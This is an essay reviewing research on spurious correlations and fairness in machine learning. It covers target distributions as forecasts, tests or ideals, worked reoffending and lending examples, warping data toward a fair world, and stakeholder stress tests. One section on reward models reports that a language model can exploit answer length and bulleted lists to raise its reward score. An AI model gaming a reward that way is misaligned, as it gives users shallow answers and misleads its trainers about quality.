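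The researchers separate questions of fact from questions of value, and say that anyone who writes a question of value must state which values it assumes. One of their own benchmarks assumes that employers should try harder to recruit groups that are underrepresented in an occupation. Someone who opposes affirmative action would grade answers to it differently, and the researchers invite users to choose only the benchmarks whose values they accept.

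Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models can often recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, to decide whether group differences mattered before answering. On the questions of value, this gave the best score for recognising differences in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. But correctly telling a model whether differences mattered sometimes failed to improve its final answer, or made it worse. The researchers take their correct answers from Wang and colleagues' benchmarks and defend those answers partly by appealing to the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities should benefit the least advantaged.

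### Length and lists in reward models

A similar problem arises with reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and usually learn from people's preferences. *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) describes length and bulleted lists as spurious features that a language model can exploit to raise its score. In its example, a student asks for an analysis of Napoleon's influence on Europe and gets a shallow outline, because answers with lists tended to be preferred in the training data. The paper formally defines a feature as spurious if it barely correlates with an answer's true quality, and explains that the feature may have correlated with quality in training but not at test time. It accepts that bullet points might track correctness in one domain and be irrelevant in another, such as abstract mathematical proofs. But someone who asks for a packing list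 wants a list, and someone who asks for a thorough explanation may want a long answer. Whether a reward model should favour either feature therefore depends on what users ask for and what they value. CARMO has a language model write new criteria for each request, which leaves that model to judge what the user would value.

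## A target distribution as a forecast, a test or an ideal

Developers choose target populations for different purposes. The hospital next to the miners' retirement home would choose its own future patients, because its doctors will treat them. Marks and colleagues chose equal numbers of male and female nurses and professors, because they wanted to find out whether their classifier had learned profession or gender. An employer might choose a world in which gender has no influence on who becomes a surgeon, because its managers think they should judge candidates as they would in that world.

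A target distribution can be a forecast of the data the model will encounter, a test of what the model relies on, or an ideal world that the model should treat as if it were real. Each of these uses needs a different kind of evidence.

Later data can show that a forecast was wrong. If the hospital expects 90% of its pneumonia patients next year to be men, its staff can check by counting.

A test should show whether the score depends on the model's use of the attribute, so it has to vary the attribute and keep everything else the same. It does not have to match a real population. If the birds in Waterbirds had rougher edges on the unusual backgrounds, a low score there might be due to the edges rather than the water. Bell and Wang write that such "stress tests" can go wrong when researchers characterise data they have not seen, and again when they find or make examples to represent it. They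 mention a proposal that parties with different interests, including developers and users, should define the tests.

An ideal is not a prediction, so later data cannot show that it was wrong. If outcomes keep differing between two groups, that gives someone who thinks the difference is unjust no reason to change their mind. The case for an ideal rests on moral argument and on facts about how the difference arose.

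The same population can be a forecast, a test or an ideal. A researcher might choose a population of pneumonia patients with equal numbers of men and women because they expect a city's clinics to see that mix, because it is convenient for checking whether a model uses sex, or because of their view about who should bear the risk of a missed diagnosis.

### Two groups with recorded rates of 30% and 20%

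Suppose a court wants to know each defendant's chance of reoffending within two years. It has records of 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B, with recorded reoffending rates of 30% and 20%. For simplicity, assume the records contain nothing else useful for prediction. A model that uses group membership predicts 30% for everyone in A and 20% for everyone in B. A model that ignores it predicts 25% for everyone.

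The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and what happens (1 if the person reoffends, 0 if not). If the rate in the target is p and the model predicts q, the average loss is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The first part is unavoidable, and the second is the cost of predicting the wrong rate. Here are three worlds that would all produce the same records:

- **Accurate records.** People in A do reoffend more often, and the court wants a forecast.
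- **Unequal policing.** In both groups 40% reoffend, but the police catch three quarters of the reoffenders in A and half of those in B.
- **Past injustice.** The records are accurate, but the gap exists because the state long kept group A out of good schools and jobs. The designer believes that A's rate would otherwise have been 20% and wants the court to treat defendants accordingly.

| World and target | Rates in the target (A, B) | Loss using group | Loss ignoring group | Is the correlation spurious? |
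|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate records, forecast | 30%, 20% | 0.1850 | 0.1875 | No |
| Unequal policing, true reoffending | 40%, 40% | 0.2650 | 0.2625 | Yes |
| Past injustice, forecast | 30%, 20% | 0.1850 | 0.1875 | No |
| Past injustice, ideal | 20%, 20% | 0.1650 | 0.1625 | Yes |

Whether the police catch reoffenders equally often in both groups is a factual question that surveys of victims might help to settle. More arrest records from the same police would not help, because next year's records would again show 30% and 20%, and the model that uses group membership would again look accurate. Later data can test a forecast only if they measure the outcome being forecast, which here is reoffending rather than arrest.

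Unequal policing is a realistic possibility. *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) cites evidence that the police arrest Black Americans at a higher rate than White Americans for the same crime. Anthis and Veitch's theorem leaves out this measurement error. Ignoring group membership would not fully correct it either. The model that gives everyone 25% treats the groups equally, but its estimate is 15 points too low for both. To get the correct figure of 40%, the court would have to divide each group's recorded rate by the share of that group's reoffenders the police catch (0.30/0.75 and 0.20/0.50), so it would need to know which records belong to which group.

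In the world with past injustice, the claim that A's rate would have been 20% is also factual, though nobody can observe it. Whether the court should act on that figure is a moral question. Two people who accept the figure could still disagree, because one thinks defendants should not bear the consequences of what the state did to their group and the other thinks the court's first duty is to protect future victims. If the court uses 20% for everyone, about 300 of the 1,000 people in A will reoffend rather than 200. The designer expected this difference, so it does not show that the ideal is wrong, but it may be a reason not to use the ideal for this decision.

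### Trusting the records or assuming that groups are equal

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) attribute many disputes about fairness to the assumptions people make about records. They distinguish between what a decision-maker wants to know (the construct), what the decision-maker can measure (the observation) and the decision. For example, a college might want to admit applicants with grit but have only their answers to a survey about it.

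Friedler and colleagues then describe two worldviews. According to "what you see is what you get", the measurements closely reflect the construct. According to "we're all equal", the groups are essentially alike in the construct, so a difference in their measurements comes from the measuring process. They call a procedure fair if people who are close in the construct get similar decisions, and show that a procedure can guarantee this only under the first worldview. A guarantee against discrimination between groups requires the second. Since nobody can observe the construct directly, Friedler and colleagues want researchers to state which worldview they assume.

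Yeom and Tschantz connect each worldview to a fairness criterion. They say that a model amplifies disparity if its decisions differ more between groups than the construct does. If the groups are equal in the construct, any difference in decisions is too large, which leads to demographic parity. If the records are accurate, equalised odds is enough to prevent amplification. To see why, suppose a model flags a share t of the people who reoffend and a share f of those who don't, in both groups. The share of a group that it flags is then

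f + (t − f) × (the group's reoffending rate)

The groups' flag rates differ by (t − f) times the difference in their recorded reoffending rates, so they never differ by more than the recorded rates do. Suppose the court gets better files, and a new model flags 80% of recorded reoffenders and 20% of the others. It flags 38% of A and 32% of B. If the records are accurate, this six-point difference is acceptable, because the true rates differ by ten points. If unequal policing produced the ten-point difference in the records, the true rates are equal and the same model amplifies disparity.

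Yeom and Tschantz think neither worldview is likely to be true in practice, and propose hybrids with a parameter for how biased the records are. If policing explained half of the gap in the example, the true difference would be five points, and a six-point difference would be slightly too large. They see their tests as a reason to investigate a model further, and they offer no algorithm for passing them because a model can pass one test and still discriminate in other ways.

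Reuben Binns, in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), uses the two worldviews to argue that fairness to individuals and fairness to groups do not really conflict. The disagreement is about how far to trust the records, and someone who trusts them can express that view by comparing similar individuals or by choosing a group criterion such as calibration.

But "we're all equal" can mean two things, and *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2021) argues that Friedler and colleagues should have distinguished them. Groups might have equal abilities today that a test measures badly, or they might have had equal potential at birth, with unequal schools and incomes producing real differences since then. Hertweck and colleagues call the second process "life's bias". In a lending example they take from Binns, women have worse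 repayment records than men. That could be because lenders quietly allow men to pay late, or because women are more often single parents and have less money to spare.

Friedler and colleagues didn't separate the two meanings because the mathematics is the same, as in the reoffending example, where ignoring group membership lowers the loss by 0.0025 in both cases. But the justifications differ. Correcting for bad measurement improves a lender's estimate of who will repay, while correcting for life's bias worsens it, so the lender needs a moral reason to do so. Hertweck and colleagues add that not every difference that arises after birth is unjust, and that even an unjust one does not always justify demographic parity.

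### A fictitious world in which race has no effect

Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022) make the ideal explicit in *What Is Fairness?*. They start from Aristotle's principle that equals should be treated equally and unequals unequally. Since no two people are alike in every way, someone has to choose which differences matter for a given decision. For a court, the relevant quantity might be a defendant's true probability of reoffending, π.

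They call a decision descriptively unfair if two defendants have the same π but a model's mistake leads to different treatment, which is the problem with unequal policing. They call it normatively unfair if π really differs because of a protected attribute such as ethnicity, and society has decided that defendants should not bear the consequences. The court should then use ψ, the probability in a "fictitious, normatively desired" (FiND) world where protected attributes have no direct or indirect effect on the outcome. In the example with past injustice, someone in group A has a π of 30% and a ψ of 20%.

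People outside machine learning must answer three questions before a developer can build such a model: which attributes are protected, what makes two people equal for this decision, and how their treatment should depend on that equality. Bothmann and colleagues note that officials already answer these questions without a model. Bothmann and colleagues also allow for the opposite policy, in which the law takes a protected attribute into account to help the people who have it.

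Data from the fictitious world do not exist, so developers have to approximate them by altering real data, a process the paper calls warping. Its method keeps each person's rank within their own group. For example, if a non-White defendant has more previous offences on record than 90% of non-White people of the same age, the method replaces that number with one higher than the number for 90% of White people of that age.

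Bothmann and colleagues tried this on COMPAS, a set of American court records. The method lowered one 63-year-old non-White man's count of previous offences from 23 to 15, and his predicted chance of reoffending fell from 83% to 30%. Part of this fall came from retraining the model on the warped data, because the retrained model gave previous offences about a third of their former weight. On average, predictions fell by 9.2 percentage points for non-White people and by about half a point for White people, but they rose for 24% of non-White people. The researchers present this as an illustration and say that a real application would need a more complex causal diagram. Without data from the fictitious world, nobody can check whether 30% is right for this man.

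Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, show that several conflicts between fairness criteria disappear in the fictitious world. Because the protected attribute and the outcome are unrelated there, a model can satisfy demographic parity, equalised odds and equal predictive value together without losing accuracy. In simulations where the researchers generated both worlds, the rate of positive predictions differed between groups by 17.5 percentage points in the "real" world and 1.3 in the fictitious one. Two warping methods reduced the difference to 1.8 points.

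They then used 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin, where lenders had approved 67.9% of White applicants and 48.6% of Black ones. The results table lists the fictitious world's values for these data as "unknown", so they checked indirectly, by training models on the real data with an increasingly strong penalty for giving the two groups different average predictions. A stronger penalty made the models worse on unaltered test data but better on warped test data. Leininger and colleagues conclude from this that the warped data approximate the fictitious world.

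That conclusion is too strong. Warping had already removed most of the link between race and approval from the test data, so a model that doesn't use the link should do better there. Two different warping methods passed this check, which confirms that the link was removed but not that these are the decisions lenders would have made in a world without racial disadvantage.

Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues (2025), in *Privilege Scores*, subtract the prediction for a person in the fair world from the prediction for the same person in the real one. In an invented example, a bank's model gives a woman called Amina a 30% chance of repaying a mortgage, and a model of a world without gender discrimination gives her 97%. Her score is −0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.90 to −0.55. The interval reflects uncertainty in estimating the models and the warping from limited data, but not the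 possibility that the causal diagram is wrong or that the bank and Amina have different fair worlds in mind. The paper describes how the bank might reply that Amina's career explains part of the score and is a legitimate reason to expect a higher risk.

### The law and the clinic as sources of a target

An ideal can come from law as well as from a designer's own moral views. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell draw one from European Union law. They distinguish bias-preserving fairness metrics, which maintain existing inequality, from bias-transforming metrics, which help to change it. For example, a metric that balances error rates between groups, measured against past outcomes, takes those outcomes as given. They argue that EU non-discrimination law aims at substantive equality, which means reducing existing inequality as well as stopping new discrimination.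 They therefore recommend bias-transforming metrics, and say that organisations which use bias-preserving ones to make decisions about individuals may have to justify them legally.

Their main example is the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used in 2020 when the pandemic prevented school-leaving exams. It adjusted pupils' grades to match their school's past results, so a strong pupil at a weak school could lose a university place because of how earlier pupils had done. The algorithm raised grades at small private schools and lowered them at large state schools. After a public outcry, the authorities raised grades to match teachers' predictions.

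Wachter and colleagues distinguish two problems. Capping a strong pupil's grade was a technical fault that a better forecast of that pupil's exam result would have avoided. But some schools had poor results because of long-standing inequalities in teaching and support, and even a perfect forecast would have reproduced those inequalities. Their legal argument gives developers in the EU a reason to care about the second problem whatever their politics, but developers elsewhere would need a different reason.

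In medicine, a target distribution can be unobserved without being a moral ideal. The philosopher Eran Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, argues that clinicians usually want to predict what would happen in circumstances other than the actual ones. For example, a doctor deciding whom to treat needs to know each patient's risk without treatment, but hospital records show how patients fared with the treatment they received. A model can predict the records well and still mislead the doctor. Unlike an ideal, this kind of target can be checked against evidence, since a randomised trial can show how similar patients fare without the treatment.

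### Nurses, chief executives and abusive posts

Bell and Wang imagine an image generator that returns mostly women in uniform when asked for a nurse and mostly men in suits when asked for a CEO. Most nurses worldwide are women and most CEOs of S&P 500 companies are men, so the pictures reflect stable facts. Bell and Wang think people could still rightly criticise the generator for reinforcing stereotypes. Its designers have to choose between showing the world as it is and showing it as it could be if occupations depended less on gender.

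Counting can settle part of this dispute. If 85% of nurses are women and the generator shows a woman 99 times out of 100, it misrepresents even the present world. If it shows a woman 85 times out of 100, anyone who objects has to appeal to an ideal or to the picture's purpose. A magazine illustrating an article about today's hospital staff has good reason to want 85%, while a college that hopes to recruit more men into nursing might prefer half.

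Bell and Wang's other example, the stable correlation between abuse and mentions of minority groups, would not count as spurious if the target distribution is a forecast, but a filter for abusive posts that uses it can still harm the people in those groups. Suppose 30% of the posts that mention a certain minority are abusive, compared with 5% of other posts. A sarcastic phrase is four times as likely to appear in an abusive post as in a harmless one, whether or not the post mentions the minority. The probability that a post with this phrase is abusive is then 63% if it mentions the minority and 17% if it doesn't. A filter that removes every post above 50% will remove posts with the phrase that mention the minority and keep those that don't, and 37% of the posts with the phrase that it removes will be harmless.

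An ideal target would be a poor remedy here. If the designers built the model on the assumption that the minority receives no more abuse than anyone else, it would give every post containing the phrase a 17% probability of being abusive. The filter would then leave all of these posts up, although 63% of those that mention the minority are abusive. The designers could instead keep the accurate estimates and put their moral judgement into the loss, by deciding how bad each kind of mistake is. If removing a harmless post is twice as bad as leaving an abusive one up, the filter should remove only posts with a probability of abuse above 67%. The posts in the example would still stay up, but the filter would be better at finding clearer cases of abuse than one built on the ideal target.

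### Objections to ideal targets

It is hard to say what effect race or gender has on a person's life. No court can change a defendant's race to see what happens. On some views, living with certain treatment and expectations is also part of what it means to belong to a race in a particular society. If so, a world in which race has no effects may not contain races.

Bothmann and colleagues have a partial answer. In their fictitious world, everyone stays in their own racial group, and only the group's influence on later events disappears. This avoids having to imagine a White version of a Black defendant, but it still requires a causal diagram and, with their method, the assumption that people would keep their rank within their group. Leininger and colleagues acknowledge that an incorrect diagram can leave some of that influence in place. Narrower claims are easier to defend. To correct for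 unequal policing, a court only needs to know how often the police catch reoffenders in each group, not everything that race affects.

Ideals also conflict. Hertweck and colleagues compare luck egalitarians, who consider inequalities unjust if people are not responsible for them, with John Rawls, who accepted some inequalities from natural talent if they benefit the worst-off. They also mention the view that parents do nothing unjust by reading bedtime stories to their children, even if the habit is more common in some cultures and gives the children an advantage at school. A designer who holds that view would leave the advantage in the data, but a luck egalitarian might remove it.

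People who agree that an effect should be removed can still disagree about what should replace it. Leininger and colleagues alter Black applicants' data to match the distribution for White applicants, and say that the reverse would remove the effect just as well. In the reoffending example, one direction gives everyone a risk of 20% and the other gives everyone 30%. A court that detains people above 25% would release everybody in the first case and nobody in the second.

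Defenders of ideals can reply that people often agree in practice when their theories differ. Hertweck and colleagues note that both luck egalitarians and followers of Rawls would call the present United States very unjust. Bothmann and colleagues expect legislation and public debate to decide which attributes are protected, as they do now. This is a reasonable way to choose an ideal, but developers can agree that a society is unjust and still not know whether to use 20% or 30%.

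The most practical objection is that acting on an ideal in an unequal world can hurt the people it is meant to help. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, take this objection from a debate in political philosophy. They argue that it can be a mistake to close a gap between the actual world and a just one without asking how the gap arose, who is responsible for what, and what effects the intervention will have.

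Suppose 30% and 20% are loan default rates, and past injustice explains the difference. A lender who treats everyone as a 20% risk will approve more people from group A, but 300 of every 1,000 borrowers from that group will default instead of the 200 in the ideal. Yeom and Tschantz cite earlier work which found that a loan can leave borrowers worse off if they cannot repay it. Likewise, if past pollution has made a disease more common in one group, a clinic that ignored the excess would screen too few of that group's members.

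A designer can answer this objection by using both numbers. The forecast shows who is likely to have trouble repaying, and the ideal helps the designer decide who should bear the cost. The lender could charge people in group A the interest rate for a 20% risk and offer extra support to those the forecast identifies. *Privilege Scores* calculates both predictions for each person, and Bothmann, Peters and Bischl keep the estimate separate from the rule that turns it into a decision. Neither method determines whether the lender, the other borrowers or the state should pay for the extra 100 defaults.

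## The argument that the word "spurious" hides a value judgement

A lender who uses both a forecast and an ideal has to keep track of which is which. A researcher who calls the correlation between race and repayment "spurious" can skip that step, because the word fits a forecast, a test and an ideal equally well. This suggests an argument with five premises:

1. Whether a correlation is spurious depends on a target population.
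2. In the standard benchmarks, designers set the target without evidence about deployment.
3. Research on fairness debiasing takes over the word, the datasets and the metrics.
4. For sensitive attributes, choosing a target takes a value judgement.
5. The vocabulary leaves that judgement unstated.

If all five are true, people who read that race is "spuriously correlated" with an outcome may accept a moral view because they think it is a technical finding. Bell and Wang nearly make this argument when they call using the word a "rhetorical trick" that obscures how much a correlation's acceptability depends on context.

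### Relative terms that mislead nobody

The bird example supports the first premise because a background that is worth using where it matches the label 90% of the time is worth ignoring where it matches 50% of the time.

The statisticians' causal sense of "spurious" is an exception because it doesn't depend on a target distribution, but it also doesn't determine which features a model should use. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) defines spurious features as predictive but "not causally related to the target label", applies this definition to gender in CelebA and to identity terms in online comments, and presents its results as a guide to interventions. Deciding that a non-causal feature is worth removing still requires a target distribution, as the example of the tides and the moonlight shows.

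A word can depend on context and still be clear. "Expensive" means different things for a coffee and a house, and hardly anyone gets confused. *Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) defines bias in a similarly relative way, as systematic deviation from some norm. In the paper's main example, a university predicts which students will succeed. Its predictions could be statistically unbiased because they match past records, yet morally biased because they depend on gender in an illegitimate way. Qualifiers such as "statistical" and "moral" name the norm in one word. "Spurious" rarely comes with such a qualifier, so readers have to infer the standard.

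### What the designers of Waterbirds published

Sagawa and colleagues gave a statistical reason for the even mix of backgrounds in the Waterbirds test set, but no figures on where people photograph birds. They had little reason to collect any, since nobody planned to use a classifier for images of birds pasted onto backgrounds. The second premise is true of Waterbirds, but it is a rather weak complaint.

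The designers also published the proportions, their reason for the even split, and scripts for changing the main settings. Anyone who dislikes their target can build another, as Ghaznavi and colleagues did with six strengths of correlation. Publishing all this is good evidence that the designers didn't conceal their choices, but it doesn't refute the premise, because publishing a proportion doesn't show that the proportion matters to anyone.

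A defender of the benchmarks can add that a test need not resemble deployment to be useful. Carmakers learn from crashing cars into barriers at angles that few drivers will ever meet. The missing evidence about deployment becomes a problem when someone treats a benchmark score as a reason to deploy a model or as proof that it is fair.

### How much fairness research borrows

Some papers treat spurious correlation and fairness together. *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* (2025) puts Waterbirds and CelebA in the same framework as demographic parity and equalised odds. It introduces CelebA as an example of features that fail to generalise, although gender predicts hair colour about equally well in the official training and test sets. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (2026) borrows a testing method from work on spurious correlation. It adds an artificial feature that correlates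 strongly with the label in training, reverses the correlation in the test set, and measures the change in both accuracy and fairness.

Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026), in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*, take over the word and a target as well. They adapt a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, to a population where the label and the other attributes are independent:

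p_target(label, attributes) = p(label) × p(attributes)

Sakurai and Yamanishi then use the generated examples to retrain classifiers on two datasets that they say contain "strong spurious correlations between sensitive attributes and target outcomes". One is Jigsaw, a collection of online comments labelled by toxicity. The other is LSAC, a set of records of American law students used to predict who will pass the bar exam. For LSAC, the formula describes a world in which people of every race pass at the same rate. They explain that they want to control each condition independently, which is a good reason to build a flexible generator, but they do not argue in the main text that a predictor of exam results should fit that world.

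But much fairness research never needed to borrow the vocabulary of spurious correlation. De-Arteaga and colleagues objected to compounding past injustice, and Karvonen and Marks wanted equal interview rates for otherwise identical résumés. Jones and colleagues treat equality between groups as a separate aim that involves no distribution shift.

The borrowing also went in both directions. Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions*, point out that domain generalisation researchers arrived independently at the main fairness metrics and used them to make models more robust. Fairness researchers were already leaving the population out of their arguments. When ProPublica accused COMPAS, a program American courts use to predict reoffending, of treating Black defendants unfairly, its developer replied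 that it met a different fairness criterion. Lopez-Paz and colleagues find that the dispute included little discussion of the population behind the figures, which was defendants in one Florida county. A program that met either criterion there might well fail it in another state.

So the third premise holds for some papers but not others. Bell and Wang's survey can't show how many, because it sampled papers that mention spurious correlations or shortcuts. To find out how often fairness papers rely on the word, someone would have to start from a sample of fairness papers.

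### Inductive risk

The fourth premise seems easy to establish with a general argument from the philosophy of science, which Richard Rudner put forward in 1953 and Heather Douglas revived in 2000. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough. That depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, which is a question of values. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* (draft, December 2025) repeats an example from the philosopher G. M. Johnson, in which more mistakes are acceptable from a program that detects people if it switches on an office light than if it steers a car.

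The law-school results show how this works for debiasing. Sakurai and Yamanishi compared their method with an existing one that reweights the training data:

| Predicted to pass | Standard training | Reweighting | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-White people who passed | 85.4% | 100.0% | 83.9% |
| Non-White people who failed | 38.5% | 99.0% | 31.3% |
| White people who passed | 99.0% | 98.7% | 97.2% |
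| White people who failed | 89.7% | 84.5% | 74.9% |

Suppose a law school uses the predictions to offer free tutoring to students who are likely to fail. Reweighting would miss 99% of the non-White students who need help, while the new method would miss 31.3%. If the school uses the predictions for admissions instead, a wrong prediction of failure is the worse mistake for an applicant. In this test, the new method wrongly predicted failure for 16.1% of the non-White people who passed, and reweighting did so for none. (The figures come from a single run, so the small differences between standard training and the new method may be due to chance.) Calling either method an improvement therefore requires deciding which mistake matters more.

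Philosophers usually take Richard Jeffrey to have replied to Rudner that scientists can report probabilities and let others decide what to do with them. A developer could likewise give the law school a probability for each student and let the school choose the threshold. Sterkenburg notes that Jeffrey himself saw "great difficulties" in this view.

The reply has a further weakness for target distributions, because the probability itself depends on the target. In the earlier reoffending example, a defendant from group A had a risk of 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the target. A developer who reports a probability leaves the threshold open but has already chosen one of these target populations.

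### Sterkenburg on arguments that go too quickly

Johnson and another philosopher, Ravit Dotan, argue more broadly that values are unavoidable in machine learning. Many models fit any finite set of examples, so a learning algorithm needs assumptions that go beyond the data. Johnson argues that nobody can cleanly separate the scientific standards behind such assumptions from social and political ones. Dotan reaches a similar conclusion from "no free lunch" theorems about learning algorithms.

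Sterkenburg thinks both arguments are too quick, since a developer can get assumptions from knowledge of the subject. His example is a 1989 program by Yann LeCun and colleagues that read handwritten digits. They built its network to look for the same small shapes everywhere in an image, because a shape that helps to identify a digit in one place will probably help in another. This gave them a non-political reason to expect the design to make the program more accurate.

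Sterkenburg nevertheless accepts the conclusion, and supports it with examples of what developers do in practice. The same designers chose an error measure that suited their training procedure, although others were available. They also took their digits from mail that passed through Buffalo, New York, so they had to judge that the handwriting in it was representative enough. Scientific reasons did not fully determine such choices. Many were made for convenience, and he leaves open whether to group convenience with social and ethical values.

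He concentrates on the learning algorithm and, like Johnson, sets aside the choice of problem and data, where both expect values to enter. He also suggests that a fairness criterion can be part of the goal, which a developer settles before asking how to learn from limited data. A target distribution seems to be part of the goal too. The fourth premise therefore doesn't need the argument from underdetermination. A court with unlimited records would know exactly how often each group reoffends, but it would still have to decide whether to act on that rate or on the rate in a more just world.

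Sterkenburg also uses a distinction between motivating and justifying reasons. A politician who owns a nursing home may vote for better healthcare for the elderly because it will make him richer, but defend the vote by pointing to real deficiencies in care. Similarly, a researcher may choose gender in CelebA because the annotations are there and earlier papers used them. These reasons explain the choice but do not justify treating gender as spurious. The fourth premise is more plausible as a claim about what would justify the target than about what motivated the researcher.

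### Factual errors and legal rules

Some justifications are factual. In *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, a draft, the legal scholar Cofone (2025) argues that accuracy is always relative to the outcome developers choose to predict. Cofone discusses arrest records as a measure of reoffending, citing estimates that police are on average more than twice as likely to arrest a Black suspect as a White one, and others that put the gap between 9% and 22%.

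The size of such a gap can change which group has the higher rate after adjustment. The two groups, A and B, have recorded reoffending rates of 30% and 20%. If the police catch half of the reoffenders in group B, its true rate is 40%. Group A's true rate is then 50% if the police are 1.2 times as likely to catch a reoffender from A as one from B, but 30% if they are twice as likely. Which adjustment is correct does not depend on anyone's moral views.

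*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) uses "spurious" for a fault in a test. Suppose researchers want to know whether a program describes pictures of women and men differently. In their test set, 80% of the women but only 40% of the men are in kitchens. The program mentions cooking for 90% of kitchen pictures and 10% of the others, regardless of the person's gender, so it mentions cooking for 74% of the women and 42% of the men. Anyone measuring the effect of gender should correct for the kitchens, even if they see nothing wrong with stereotypes.

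However, facts don't settle every choice of outcome. Fazelpour and Danks point out that their university could define success by first-year grades or by second-year grades. If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, they could lose places or financial aid under the first definition. The university can use its records to measure the difference, but it still has to decide what it means by success.

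Laws can settle some of these questions in advance. According to Fazelpour and Danks, American courts often apply strict scrutiny to decisions that explicitly use attributes such as race. But a rule about which inputs a model may use does not specify a population in which the model should be accurate. As with gender in the biographies, deleting race from the data rarely removes its influence, since a home postcode can stand in for it. Many debiasing methods also require data on each person's group, so a rule against using race may restrict attempts to correct for that influence. EU law may favour a more ambitious aim, as Wachter and colleagues argue, but developers would still have to translate that aim into data.

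Where a law does settle the matter, a legislature or court has made the value judgement and the developer can cite it. That weakens the idea that each developer must make a personal moral choice, but the judgement is still not a technical one.

The fourth premise is therefore too broad. Someone may reject a correlation because the sample is distorted, because the labels are wrong, or because the correlation is likely to change. Each is a reason to expect a model that ignores the correlation to be more accurate. If none of these reasons applies, and the correlation is real and likely to last, calling it spurious does take a value judgement. An exception is a researcher who only wants to find out what a model relies on and makes no claim about what it should rely on.

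### Concealed, unnoticed or unstated

The terminology in *Let Samples Speak* (2025) can leave a value judgement unstated. The paper describes data by ρ, the probability that an attribute matches the label. When ρ is 0.5, the two are unrelated, and the paper calls this the "true data distribution" and the sampling "fair". Any other value counts as biased sampling. This is reasonable for a dataset whose curator happened to pick too many cows on grass. But if the label is "nurse" and the attribute is gender, a perfectly random sample of the workforce would count as biased, even though no census has found the "true" distribution.

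Other researchers who use the same vocabulary are much more open about their reasons or assumptions. Creager and colleagues gave unequal treatment as their reason. Makar and D'Amour, and Jones and colleagues, stated their assumptions and left the ethical question unresolved. More than a quarter of the papers in Bell and Wang's survey objected to correlations because of harm, which is an appeal to values. The word "spurious" does not prevent writers from stating a judgement, so the fifth premise describes a habit they can avoid.

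Papers also vary in how open they are. Sakurai and Yamanishi state their target as an exact formula but give no moral or factual reason for applying it to exam results. A paper that mentions harm may give a reason but not specify a population. Readers need both a precise target and a reason for it to judge whether the method suits their purpose.

How serious the habit is depends on what "hidden" means. If it means *concealed*, researchers know they are making a value judgement and keep it from their readers. There is little evidence for this. Bell and Wang's phrase "rhetorical trick" may suggest deliberate concealment, but they studied published papers and did not interview or observe researchers. Cofone's claim that talk of a trade-off between fairness and accuracy "shields decision-makers" is about a different phrase, and the shielding could be unintentional.

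If "hidden" means *unnoticed*, researchers don't realise that they have made a choice. This is plausible. The repeated claim that the correlation in CelebA disappears in the test set is some indirect evidence for it. Perhaps few people had asked which population they were testing on. But researchers may also omit a judgement because they think it is obvious or are short of space. Interviews could help separate these explanations.

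The evidence best supports the weakest reading, that the judgement is often *unstated*, as with the unnamed distributions in Bell and Wang's survey. They also note that papers are one of the few ways policymakers and the public can see into the field, so an unstated reason may be as inaccessible to these readers as a concealed one.

An unstated assumption does little harm when nearly everyone shares it, such as the assumption that a cow on a beach should not count as a camel. But people disagree about gender and race, and Fazelpour and Danks explain why such disagreement matters more for algorithms than for many policies. Politicians with different values can often support the same law, whereas developers with different values will almost always want to optimise different quantities and so end up with different models. If the developers don't state their aims, a user who compares the models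 may mistake a moral disagreement for a difference in quality.

### Tests from several interested parties

Lopez-Paz and colleagues want people to meet every claim that a system is fair with the question "Fair under what examples, and collected by whom?" They propose that people with an interest in the system, such as developers, journalists, activists and those it affects, each collect examples that reflect their concerns. Each collection would serve as a stress test with its own pass mark. The system would be fair with respect to the tests it passes, and its documentation would list every result separately.

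The tests can be specific. For a camera that wrongly warned that Asian people had blinked, the test would be pictures of Asian people with their eyes open. A test may contain a single example if one mistake would be unacceptable. Tests may also expire as social norms change. Some testers can keep their examples private so that developers can't train on them. Lopez-Paz and colleagues also describe a digital signature that ties predictions to a particular version of a model, so that a company can't quietly replace the model after a complaint.

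They require real examples because someone could otherwise invent a test to make a system pass or fail. Waterbirds would not qualify under that rule, because its images were made by pasting birds onto backgrounds.

The proposal makes the choice of population visible and gives more people a part in it. It doesn't settle who counts as an interested party, who sets the pass marks, or what to do when tests conflict. Suppose one group of birdwatchers submits pictures in which the background matches the bird 95% of the time and demands 90% accuracy. Another submits pictures with a 50% match and demands 80%. As before, shape is right 85% of the time. If a classifier follows the background in a share λ of the cases where the two clues disagree, its accuracy is

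(1 − λ) × 85% + λ × (how often the background matches)

The first test requires λ to be at least 1/2 and the second requires it to be at most 1/7, so no classifier that relies on these two clues can pass both. Lopez-Paz and colleagues offer no formula for combining results because they want the parties to discuss such conflicts. A failed test might lead to better data, a narrower use for the system, or a decision not to use machine learning at all.

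They also mention practical obstacles. For example, outsiders may have no access to a bank's lending system, and may face legal trouble for sending too many queries to an online system.

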